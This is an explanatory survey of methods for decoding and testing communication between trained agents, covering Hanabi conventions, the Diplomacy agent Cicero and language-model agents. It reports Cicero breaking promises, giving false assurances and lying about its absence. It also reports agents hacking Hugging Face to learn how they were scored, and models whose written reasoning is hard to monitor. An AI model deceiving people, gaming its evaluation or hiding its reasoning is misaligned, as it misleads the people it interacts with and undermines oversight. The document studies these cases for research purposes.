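A translation method that works on generated languages may still fail on a code that agents learned in training, because that code may break rules that every generated language follows. Researchers could test a proposed dictionary by writing new messages from its entries and sending them to the trained receiver. If 3-6 means "not gray," adding it to a message or removing it should change which images the receiver accepts.

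## Decoding protocols in cooperative games

A translation of a message about photographs is easy to test because the receiver responds by choosing a photograph. In a game with movement, agents may send a symbol at every step for hundreds of steps, and many of those symbols may make no difference. For example, when each of two players can reach a ball alone, neither needs to know where the other is. The sender then gains nothing by using symbols consistently, so a dictionary fitted to the whole recording would mix useful messages with noise.

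Even when a message is useful, it can be hard to tell whether it describes the sender's situation or tells the partner what to do. A symbol that one player sends from the top of the screen could mean "I am at the top" or "go to the bottom," and the partner would go to the bottom in either case. The drone's code in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* carried information about both the goal's location and the direction the vehicle had to steer. If the players can see each other, a message about where the sender is heading may also repeat what the sender's movement already shows.

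A working procedure for such games has four steps:

1. Find the moments when a different incoming message would change the receiver's action.
2. Replace messages with noise at those moments, then only at the other moments, and compare the scores.
3. Train a classifier to predict a candidate meaning, such as the sender's position, from messages sent when they matter.
4. Substitute a message with a different decoded meaning, and check whether the receiver does what that meaning predicts.

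### Pong with two players

Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) carried out the first three steps on two games in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*. In Multi-Agent Pong, two players must keep two balls from hitting a wall. In Collectors, they move around an open area and must reach each target before its countdown ends. A catch earns 1 point. After a miss, each player loses 1 point and the episode ends. The players cannot see each other, but each receives the message the other sent one step earlier. Their networks have no memory, so researchers don't have to account for messages that take effect much later.

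With the channel, average reward passed 100 in Pong and reached up to 40 in Collectors, whereas without it, reward leveled off at about 25 and 10, respectively. During training, the researchers tracked the saliency of incoming messages for the agents' choice of action. This measure rose along with reward but became unreliable for longer messages, and the researchers recommend it only for exploration.

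For the trained agents, they measured sensitivity by trying other messages in place of the real one:

s = maxₘ′ D[ π(a | o, m) ‖ π(a | o, m′) ],

where m is the real message, m′ is a replacement and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike CIC, this score doesn't drop to zero when the sender always sends the same message in a given situation. It can, however, be high because of a replacement that the sender would never use there. Wolff and colleagues counted a moment as sensitive if the score exceeded 0.02. That is a low bar, since a shift from 50–50 to 60–40 between two actions is enough to pass it.

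They then replaced messages with noise. Longer episodes mean better play:

| Game and message length | No noise | Noise at insensitive moments | Noise at sensitive moments | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1 symbol | 844 | 803 | 444 | 460 |
| Pong, 3 symbols | 876 | 846 | 379 | 437 |
| Collectors, 1 symbol | 231 | 256 | 47 | 47 |
| Collectors, 4 symbols | 99 | 85 | 83 | 76 |

In the first three rows, the sensitivity score correctly identified the moments when messages mattered. In the last row it did not, because noise at moments scored as insensitive did almost as much damage as noise at moments scored as sensitive.

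Wolff and colleagues conclude that the agents use the channel only when they need to coordinate, although training did not penalize them for using it more. Plots of single episodes support this, with sensitivity rising in short spikes in Pong and more often in Collectors. The noise test doesn't show how rarely the agents used the channel. If nearly every moment were sensitive, noise at the few remaining moments would also do little harm, and the paper does not report what share of moments passed the threshold. Noise can also mislead the receiver, and in Collectors it left agents worse off than agents trained without a channel.

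The researchers trained classifiers on messages from sensitive moments to find out what the messages encoded. In Pong, a classifier given both players' messages identified which player was higher on the screen 68–72 percent of the time. In Collectors, the classifier predicted which targets the players would be moving toward five steps later with 66–79 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 88–93 percent in Pong and 93–96 percent in Collectors when the classifiers received one player's full observation, including the message.

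The higher figures are difficult to interpret because the classifier may be able to infer part of the answer from the observation alone. A player next to one ball, for example, can guess that its partner is near the other. Wolff and colleagues consider this less likely at moments when the players depend on messages, but they could have settled the question by training a classifier on observations without messages. The Pong result also has a simpler explanation than messages about relative position. If each player reported only whether it was near the top or the bottom, a classifier that saw both reports could work out who was higher.

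The researchers did not substitute messages with known meanings, which could have distinguished an announcement from a request in Collectors. With three targets on the screen, "I am taking the second" leaves the partner free to choose between the other two, while "take the first" does not.

### Foraging for the better item

In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of human language in the messages of foraging agents. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid that contains two items with different scores. Each agent sees only the nine cells centered on itself and cannot see the other agent. Each learns the score of only one item, and both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At each step, each agent sends one of four symbols.

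One of the properties, interchangeability, means that an agent understands the messages it produces. The researchers tested it by pairing agents with copies of themselves.

| Training | Success with other agents | Success with a copy of itself | Similarity of the agents' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, always together | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents, sometimes with copies of themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
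| Three agents, in changing pairs | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

The first pair had developed two one-way codes, as pairs also did in Kondylidis and colleagues' version of the Lewis game. Someone decoding such a pair needs a separate dictionary for each direction. In both studies, adding a third agent led to a shared code. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues measure interchangeability as success with others divided by success with a copy, and treat high values as good. But that formula gives the first pair a score of 15 and the others about 1. They describe the score as leveling off near 1 in larger populations, which suggests that they computed the inverse ratio.

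Another property, displacement, is the ability to refer to things beyond the here and now. To test this, the researchers had two items appear at different times during the first six steps, while the agents were frozen on opposite sides of the grid. The agents then had to collect the items in order of appearance, and could exchange messages only when they were in neighboring cells. Any message about when an item appeared therefore referred to the past. Groups of three agents succeeded 97.5 percent of the time, and logistic regression on their messages predicted the items' positions and times of appearance better than chance.

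Beating chance is a weak test here, because the task requires only the order. With six possible times, a blind guess is right one time in six. But if a message revealed only that an item was the earlier of the two, guessing "step 1" would be right a third of the time, because the earlier item appears at step 1 in 5 of the 15 possible pairs of times. Accuracy would have to exceed one third to show that the messages convey more than "earlier" and "later."

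Decoding worked better on the vectors that agents use to represent symbols than on the symbols' ID numbers. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suggest that the vectors encode more meaningful features, but each vector comes from a table with one entry per symbol, so it can't contain more information than the symbol does. A linear classifier given the raw numbers is at a disadvantage because it has to treat symbol 3 as three times symbol 1.

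The researchers also trained agents without a communication channel and tested them on pairs of high-scoring items, where an agent cannot tell from one score which item is better. These agents succeeded 40 percent of the time when they could not see each other and 60 percent when they could. Agents that could exchange messages but not see each other succeeded 85 percent of the time. The researchers take the 20-point gain from visibility as a sign that agents learned something from their partners' movements. Part of the gain may only reflect better timing, though, because two agents that followed each other to an arbitrary item would pick the right one half the time. Only the last 10 points, from 50 to 60 percent, require information about the scores.

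### Tokens that people can read

Some researchers try to produce codes that need little decoding. Bhardwaj (2025), in *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, built the speaker and listener from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The speaker sees one of six shapes in red or blue and spells a word of up to four letters, and the listener must name the shape and color. The agents settled on these words:

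| | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Diagonal cross | Upright cross | T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | b | bb, bbb | e | be | ee, eee | d |
| Blue | c | cc, ccc | a | ca | aa, aaa | f |

Replacing b with c, e with a, or d with f changes a red word into its blue counterpart. The word for an upright cross joins the words for a vertical line and a diagonal cross. These regularities are real, but the table is readable mainly because there are only twelve objects. The paper doesn't compare the code with one from another kind of network, so it gives no reason to credit the transformers. It also reports no tests with altered messages. Sending the listener "ce," which is half blue and half red, would have shown which letter determines the color.

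The code was much less clear once agents had to move. In a rescue game, an observer sends three letters to describe where a survivor is on a three-by-three grid, and a rescuer that can't see its surroundings has four turns to get there. The pair saved 65 percent of survivors, compared with 34 percent for the baseline, but their messages distinguished only two regions of the grid. When Bhardwaj added an obstacle, the pair saved 39 percent, compared with 32 percent for the baseline, and no stable code developed.

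*Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams* (Karten, 2023) gives better evidence that people can use a learned code. The agents played Predator-Prey, in which a team searches a grid for its prey, and Traffic Junction, in which cars with limited vision must cross without colliding. Each token was a learned vector, called a prototype, and typically stood for a cluster of neighboring locations. Tokens with similar vectors stood for nearby clusters. Some tokens conveyed nothing, and in further experiments agents could leave out 20 to 60 percent of their messages without doing worse.

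Karten then gave human players the agents' tokens in a game about a parent searching for a lost child. The players learned to use prototype tokens faster and better than one-hot tokens, which are all equally different from one another. The screen arranged tokens by similarity, which may also have helped. Even so, a person acting successfully on a token is stronger evidence of its meaning than a plot of the tokens.

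*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids decoding on benchmarks based on StarCraft battles by having a language model write the protocol as Python code. Anyone can then read what goes into a message, but finding out whether the receivers use it still requires an intervention. Vanderplaetse and colleagues observe that researchers have not yet extensively studied the interpretation of emergent messages.

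### Private conventions in Hanabi

Agents also develop codes when they can't communicate freely. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build a stack for each of five colors, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token on a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one color or one rank. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The rules fix a hint's literal meaning, but the choice of hint can carry an additional meaning.

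*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a clear example from agents that averaged 24.17 points out of 25:

| Hint | Literal content | Partner's next action | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | Which cards are that color | Play the newest card | Over 80% |
| White or blue | Which cards are that color | Discard the newest card | Over 25% |

Suppose the partner has just drawn a playable green 1 and also holds an old red card. The hint "red" points only to the old card, but under this convention the partner plays the green 1. This is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card. The agents sometimes played an unplayable card to give their partner information. According to the paper, about 40 percent of what players learned about their hands came through conventions, and the rest came from literal hints and card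 counting.

The first row of the table is much stronger evidence than the second. Agents may discard their newest card fairly often whatever the hint, and the 25 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they do. A substitution test would help with both rows: when "red" and "green" would each point only to old cards, researchers could swap one hint for the other. An agent following the convention should play its newest card after "red" but would have no such reason to do so after "green."

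Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, made fuller action tables, which show how often each response followed each action by one player over 1,000 games. One agent hinted the fifth color to mean "discard your first card," while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card." The agents averaged 23.97 points with partners from their own training run and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

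Other-play, which shuffles the color labels during training, raised agents' score with partners they hadn't trained with to 15.32. It cannot remove a convention that treats all colors alike, such as one agent's use of every color hint to mean "play your fifth card." *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) extended other-play to relabelings that preserve the scores of good strategies even if they change the game's rules. In the paper's tables, the agent that scored best with unfamiliar partners used rank hints more consistently to mean "play your fifth card."

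Tables of this kind can make a network's behavior look more rule-like than it is. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) calls "convention" a convenient abstraction for learned agents, since they learn a policy without explicitly encoding conventions. The tables also average over different situations. A partner may play a card after a hint only because the hint, taken literally, shows that the card is safe.

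### Separating conventions from literal hints

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) use a calculation to remove the literal content of hints. Before each play, they calculate the exact probability that the card will fail, using only the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. In one example, a card could be any of eight unseen copies, three of which would fit the stacks, so the literal risk is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If such plays failed only 10 percent of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

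They prove that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. So if the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap shows that the partner's choices revealed more than their literal content. It doesn't show that the players share a convention, because a partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards also produces a gap. A zero gap doesn't rule out extra information either, since an agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe always has a gap of zero.

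Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used the gap to locate particular conventions. They studied agents trained by off-belief learning, in which level 1 learns to read past actions only literally and each later level may read more into them. The gap grew from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, and was 26.2 for human pairs from an online community that teaches conventions. Two situations stood out:

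| Card played | Players | Literal risk of failure | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the partner has just given a color hint about | Level 5 agents | 41.1% | 0.8% |
| One without hints, just after a color hint about another card | People | 69.6% | 5.7% |

The first situation accounts for about three quarters of the level 5 gap. Fukushima and Puphal summarize the convention as "a color hint marks a card as playable." The second matches a move the human players call a finesse, in which a player hints at one card to get the partner to play another. Level 5 agents rarely made this play.

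The researchers then blocked certain plays to test how much the agents depended on them. When level 5 agents could not play a card immediately after a color hint about it, their average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later with no increase in failures, so they still treated the hinted cards as playable. Forbidding them to play any card they knew only by color lowered the score much more, by 5.77 points.

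Blocking any frequent play disrupts a game, so the researchers also blocked random plays equally often as a control. They divided plays into narrower categories and tested the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking one category at a time lowered the score little more than the control did. The eight separate losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight categories together lowered the score by 1.84 points. Testing one convention at a time can therefore make each look dispensable when agents can switch to another.

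## Dialogue tied to stated plans: the Diplomacy agent Cicero

Nobody chose the Hanabi conventions in advance, so researchers had to work them out from records of play. Another approach is to fix what messages mean beforehand, by having an agent write in a human language and base each message on an explicit plan. The best-known example is Cicero, Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* in November 2022. They relied on human games because agents that learn only by playing against themselves can develop language that people can't interpret and make moves that human allies don't expect.

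In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players, and then everyone reveals their orders at the same time. An order tells an army or fleet to hold, move to a neighboring region, carry an army across water, or support another unit, which may belong to another player. When opposing units have equal support, neither can advance, so players need each other's help. They make agreements to get it, but the rules don't enforce them.

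### Choosing the moves

Cicero starts by predicting what the other players will do. A model trained on human games estimates the probability τ(a) that a player will choose action a, given the board and the conversation. This model is easy to mislead. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model assigned a 94 percent probability to England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model's probability for Belgium rose to 85 percent.

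Cicero's planner corrects for this by assuming that players also want to score well. If everyone else's behavior stays fixed, it predicts action a with probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp( Q(a) / λ ),

where Q(a) is the player's expected final score and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the human model. Scores run from 0 to 1 and average 1/7. Suppose England has agreed to withdraw a fleet. The human model gives an 80 percent chance that it will, but attacking instead would raise England's expected score by 0.03. With λ = 0.1, the predicted chance of withdrawal is still 75 percent. With λ = 0.01, it is 17 percent. Cicero uses a range of values because it can't know which kind of player it faces. It has no separate lie detector for incoming messages and simply expects people to break promises more often when that would benefit them.

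For itself, Cicero picks the action with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 ln τ(a),

where u(a) is its own expected score and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose a after the same conversations. The second term favors moves that fit what Cicero has said, but only slightly. If the conversations make keeping a promise 100 times as likely as breaking it, the term is worth 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero will therefore break the promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points.

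Bakhtin and colleagues show that messages can change these plans. In one position, Cicero, playing France, had offered England a truce. Cicero pulled back its fleet and armies if England accepted, and attacked if England refused. When England accepted but asked Cicero to vacate two regions, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place to defend the coast. Only England's reply differed, so this intervention demonstrates positive listening, at least in this position.

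### From plan to text

The planner passes its results to a language model as an intent, a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. Cicero's actions are the orders it currently plans to give. The recipient's actions are orders for Cicero to request. To choose them, the planner considers orders that the recipient might plausibly give and that a person might propose, and picks the ones that would benefit Cicero most.

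In one of the paper's illustrations of the process, Cicero plays England and has suggested that both players move into the English Channel and block each other. France replies that it needs to move to the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy.

1. The planner takes the reply into account and chooses a move from London to the North Sea.
2. The intent pairs this move with France's move from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic.
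3. The language model receives the intent along with the board, past orders and conversation, and writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."
4. Filters check the message before Cicero sends it.

Meta trained the 2.7-billion-parameter language model on text from the internet and then on nearly 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. The players hadn't recorded the intents behind their messages, so the researchers had to infer them. The orders each player eventually gave weren't a reliable substitute, because they don't match the message if the player was lying or later changed their mind.

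The researchers instead trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations. To reduce the influence of lies, they removed the 5 percent of turns most likely to be followed by accusations such as "you lied to me last turn." To label a message, they cut off the conversation at that point and added an invented exchange in which both players say they have entered their orders. The model then predicted what the players would do if they had just reached an agreement. On 194 messages they labeled by hand, the predicted orders included the ones mentioned in the message 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simpler version.

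This method typically labels a lie with the action it promised rather than the action the liar took. The language model was trained on both honest and dishonest messages, but it learned to write text that matches whatever intent it receives. Whether a message is honest therefore depends largely on whether the planner supplies Cicero's actual plan.

To test how well the text matched the plan, two Diplomacy experts on the team rated messages for 126 situations they had selected, without knowing which model had written each one:

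| Information given to the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

The 92.9 percent figure should be compared with a baseline, because a message that mentions no moves can hardly contradict a plan. A model that never received the plan still wrote messages consistent with it 83.3 percent of the time. Adding the plan reduced the share of inconsistent messages from 16.7 to 7.1 percent.

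### Rejecting bad messages

These ratings describe messages before filtering. Cicero's filters include 16 classifiers that detect nonsense, such as the wrong region or a reply that doesn't follow from the conversation. Together they rejected 53 percent of drafts in live games.

Another filter checks whether a message fits the intent. It estimates the probability of Cicero's planned action before and after adding the message to the conversation, and rejects the message if the probability falls by more than 0.005. In a test on 1,013 messages from an early version, it caught 13 of the 20 that contradicted their intent and also rejected 24 percent of the others. About 0.9 percent of the messages that passed still contradicted their intent, compared with 2.0 percent before filtering. These figures are rough because the test included only 20 contradictions.

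A third filter prevents Cicero from revealing too much. If Cicero plans to attack a player, an honest message could warn that player to defend. Cicero therefore drafts eight messages, predicts how the recipient would respond to each, and calculates how well its planned action would then turn out. If the drafts differ enough, it discards the worst three. Experts who had a preference favored the accepted messages over the rejected ones 62 percent of the time.

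### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its opponents did not know one of the players was an AI. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

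To measure how much the messages contributed, which the league results don't show, the researchers compared Cicero's final orders with the ones it would have given before any conversation. The number of support moves that Cicero coordinated with other players rose from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, while human players managed 3.5. In simulated games against six agents that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0 percent with dialogue and 13.7 percent without it. But a version without intents or filters scored 35.5 percent, apparently because it sent more messages. The imitation agents had learned to associate many friendly messages with friendly behavior, whatever the messages contained.

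Copies of Cicero did not benefit much from the content of messages either. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games among seven copies, three of which could communicate. Cicero did best when it could send only messages about game actions, gaining 0.2 more supply centers than when it sent random messages from old games (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 centers. There is therefore evidence that intents make messages more accurate, but not that they help Cicero win games.

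### Interpretable by design

Cicero's design suggests an argument that its dialogue is interpretable without any decoding:

1. The intent behind each message is Cicero's real plan.
2. The text expresses the intent.
3. Cicero carries out the plan.
4. So anyone who reads the message knows what Cicero will do.

The intent is most clearly Cicero's real plan when it covers Cicero's own orders for the current turn. The orders it includes for the recipient are plausible ones that would help Cicero. The intent also includes orders for later turns, but to save time these come from a model that imitates people instead of the planner, so a message about next year may not be based on a plan of Cicero's own. In the league games, a separate machine handled each conversation while another updated the orders, so a message could reflect a plan that didn't account for the latest news from other conversations.

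Researchers can test whether the text expresses the intent by changing the intent. Bakhtin and colleagues gave the language model three different intents for England in the same position, and the messages changed. When the plan was to move into Norway and the Barents Sea, which threatens Russia, Cicero told Germany about both moves but asked Russia only whether an army in Norway would be a problem. It sent Russia exactly the same message under another plan, which included Norway but not the Barents Sea. The message was consistent with both plans, so Russia couldn't have told from it whether an attack was coming. A high consistency score therefore doesn't mean that a reader can recover the plan from the text.

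Cicero's messages can also include things its intent doesn't cover. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that Cicero's servers once failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. An intent contains only orders, so it could neither support nor rule out this answer. The same is true of reasons, reassurances and friendly remarks. An intent that lists an attack on Russia, for example, doesn't show whether the aim is to weaken Russia or to please Germany. Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would also control tone or cover other players' actions, but these would have been harder to label and to choose during play.

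The weakest claim is that Cicero carries out the plan. Cicero recalculates its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version at the end of the turn, so a message that was accurate when Cicero sent it can become wrong before the turn ends. The component that schedules messages doesn't receive the intent, so a change of plan doesn't by itself prompt Cicero to correct what it said earlier.

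The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a message usually doesn't contradict what Cicero planned to do this turn when it wrote the message. This is still more than researchers can usually establish about an emergent code. If an emergent message doesn't match what the sender does next, they can't easily tell whether the sender's plan changed, the message was misleading or their dictionary is wrong. With Cicero, they can look up the intent and find out which step failed. However, designers need millions of human messages and have to decide in advance what an intent can contain, while a code learned from reward can express distinctions that nobody thought of.

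### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Park and colleagues quote a claim by one of the Cicero researchers that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, and argue that the game transcripts contradict this. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. This definition doesn't require Cicero to have beliefs or intentions in the human sense.

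Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England trusted this promise, Cicero told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero planned the attack before making the promise. In other cases, Cicero agreed with a player to keep a border area free of troops and then proposed attacking that player, or attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement.

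The order of events in the North Sea example makes a simple change of plan unlikely, but the transcript doesn't show what intent the planner had produced when Cicero wrote to England. If the attack was part of the intent for that turn, the language model or the filters failed. If the promise concerned a later turn, it may have come from the model that imitates people. The logged intents could distinguish these cases. Either way, England received a false assurance, which is what matters under Park and colleagues' definition.

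Park and colleagues also write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, but Meta used that subset only for the model that labeled intents. The language model learned from the full set of messages. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) makes a stronger point about the design, classifying Cicero as deceptive because of what it leads other players to accept, even though its designers aimed for honesty. It points to the filter that conceals hostile plans. That filter can favor a vague reassurance over a warning, and the check of messages against Cicero's intent would let the reassurance through as long as it didn't make the planned attack seem less likely.

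Wongkamjan and colleagues compared how often Cicero and human players misled people in 24 games. The human players knew that some of their opponents were AI, and Cicero won 20 of the games. The researchers used a program to extract promised and suggested moves from messages. They counted a commitment as broken if the promised move was missing from the sender's final orders, and an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move they had not originally planned.

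| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word less often than human players did and was only about half as good as they were at persuading people. Wongkamjan and colleagues see both results as signs that it hasn't mastered communication in Diplomacy.

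The low rates are uncertain because the program made many mistakes. In a check of 4,792 messages, it found 20 of the 28 broken commitments experts had identified, but it also flagged 19 messages that were fine. At that rate, about 28 of the 53 messages it flagged from Cicero to people would be false alarms. If false alarms are equally common for every sender, removing them would widen the gap between Cicero and people. But the rates are per message, not per promise, so Cicero could also score well by sending more messages that promise nothing. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a study of language models playing the game, avoids this problem by using another model to identify promises and reporting the share that players broke. Players most often broke promises of support or joint attack.

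Players in the 24 games, however, marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. These judgments are weak evidence because people were bad at recognizing lies. Of the 162 messages from other people that they suspected, only five were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies, and about three would match by chance. People also reported lying in about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2 percent of their messages to each other.

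These figures don't separate lying from changing plans, because the researchers compared promises with final orders. They had logged Cicero's intents, but used them to measure persuasion. Comparing each promise with Cicero's intent when it made the promise would show how often Cicero promised something it wasn't planning to do.

### Detecting deceptive proposals

Players can't see each other's intents, so they have to judge a proposal by its likely consequences. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector that uses the part of Cicero that estimates expected scores. It converts a proposal into orders and calculates three quantities:

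- Bait is what the recipient would gain by following the proposal if the proposer kept its word.
- Switch is what the recipient would lose if it followed the proposal and the proposer broke its word.
- Edge is what a proposer who planned to break its word would gain if the recipient followed the proposal.

Suppose Austria makes Italy an offer. Italy's expected score is 0.20 if it follows its own plan, 0.26 if it accepts and Austria is honest, and 0.12 if it accepts and Austria betrays it. The bait is the 0.06 Italy gains if the offer is honest, and the switch is the 0.14 difference between Austria's honesty and its betrayal. If betrayal gives Austria 0.30 when Italy accepts and 0.22 when it doesn't, Austria's edge is 0.08. A classifier combines these values with a representation of the message's text.

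The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of them as lies:

| Method | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with Cicero's values | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1, asked whether the message was deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1, comparing proposals with predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
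| Earlier neural network | 26.3% | 17.1% |

Asking Llama, a general language model, was hardly better than flagging messages at random, which would be right 8 percent of the time. The detector was right about 19 of the 20 messages it flagged, but it missed 61 lies. Of those, 41 contained no proposal that the program could turn into orders. The detector can't catch a false claim of friendship, for instance, because the claim includes no move to evaluate.

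The comparison doesn't show how much Cicero's values contributed, because the researchers didn't test the same classifier with the text alone. The training and test messages also came from the same twelve games, which may have helped the classifier recognize particular players or situations. On a much larger collection that included games with Cicero, human reviewers agreed with 72.7 percent of the classifier's warnings. The reviewers compared promises with the sender's final orders, so they too may have counted some honest changes of plan as deception.

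## Reading messages between language-model agents

Most agents built on language models don't keep a separate record of the plan behind each message, as Cicero did. A single model interprets the situation, chooses an action and writes the message, so researchers have only the text and the model's activations to work with. The text is usually in English, so researchers don't have to decode it. But the receiver may ignore a clear message, and the message may leave out what led the sender to write it.

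Reading the text can still be very informative. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that shared a message board and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation scored them, rather than stealing answer keys.

### Testing messages in plain English

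Two agents using English may still interpret a message differently. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 protocols, the technical standards that language-model agents use to exchange requests and results. Most specify in detail how to format and deliver a message but offer little support for clarifying it or checking that the receiver understood it. For example, if one agent asks another to book a flight to Springfield, the protocol may deliver the request in the correct format but have no built-in way to settle which Springfield the sender meant.

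A message may also omit information that the sender's activations encode. Describing Anthropic's research plans in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings concern a model's reasoning, not its messages to other agents, but a model that can reach a decision without writing down its reasons may also leave them out of its messages.

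The tests of positive listening apply almost unchanged, with the rest of the receiver's prompt taking the place of its observation. When messages are in English, researchers can also test the effect of changing the wording while keeping the meaning, which is impossible with an undeciphered code.

Suppose a scout sees that the north bridge is closed and sends a message to a driver, who can't see either bridge and must choose one. The figures are invented:

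| Message the driver receives | Chance of going south | Divergence from the original (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "The north bridge is closed" | 90% | 0 |
| Paraphrase: "You can't cross at the north bridge" | 85% | 0.004 |
| Scrambled: "closed bridge the is north" | 80% | 0.014 |
| No message | 50% | 0.147 |
| Swapped: "The south bridge is closed" | 20% | 0.397 |

The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 for identical ones to 1 bit for ones that never overlap:

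JS(P, Q) = H( (P + Q)/2 ) − [ H(P) + H(Q) ]/2.

For the swapped message, the average of 90 and 20 percent is 55 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.993 bits. The two original distributions have entropies of 0.469 and 0.722 bits, which average 0.596, so the divergence is 0.397 bits.

The paraphrase barely changes the driver's usual choice and the swap reverses it, so the driver is responding to the message's meaning. If the paraphrase had changed the choice as much as the swap did, the driver would be responding to the exact wording. That could happen if the agents had trained together and given familiar words new uses.

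Scrambling has little effect here because "north," "bridge" and "closed" convey the message in any order. Scrambling "the north bridge is closed but the south bridge is open" would be a better test, because the word order determines which bridge is closed.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so some differences between conditions may be noise. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* therefore compares these differences with the differences between repeated runs on the same input. Testing the sender requires a different intervention, such as closing the south bridge instead and checking whether the scout's message changes.

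### Drift away from English

Training can change how agents use words. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained chatbots on conversations in which people traded balls, hats and books. When the chatbots practiced making better trades, they began producing lines such as "Balls have zero to me to me to me." Dhruv Batra of Facebook said the chatbots weren't rewarded for sticking to English, and compared the repetition to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

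The repetition might also have been a meaningless side effect of training. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could have changed the number of repetitions and checked whether the other chatbot made a different offer. Facebook got the chatbots to use readable English again by rewarding them for imitating people, but they then negotiated less effectively.

### Invented vocabularies

When agents use English, it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from conventions they learned before the experiment. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting with made-up labels such as "watopo." The players learned labels for 15 of 27 images, which differed in shape, color and number. They then took turns naming an image and picking it out from three distractors.

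Fifteen pairs consisted of two people, fifteen of two copies of the language model Llama 3 70B, and fifteen of a person and the model. The model's weights never changed. Its prompt listed the labels and whether the last exchange about each image had succeeded. Every label the model produced replaced the old one in the list.

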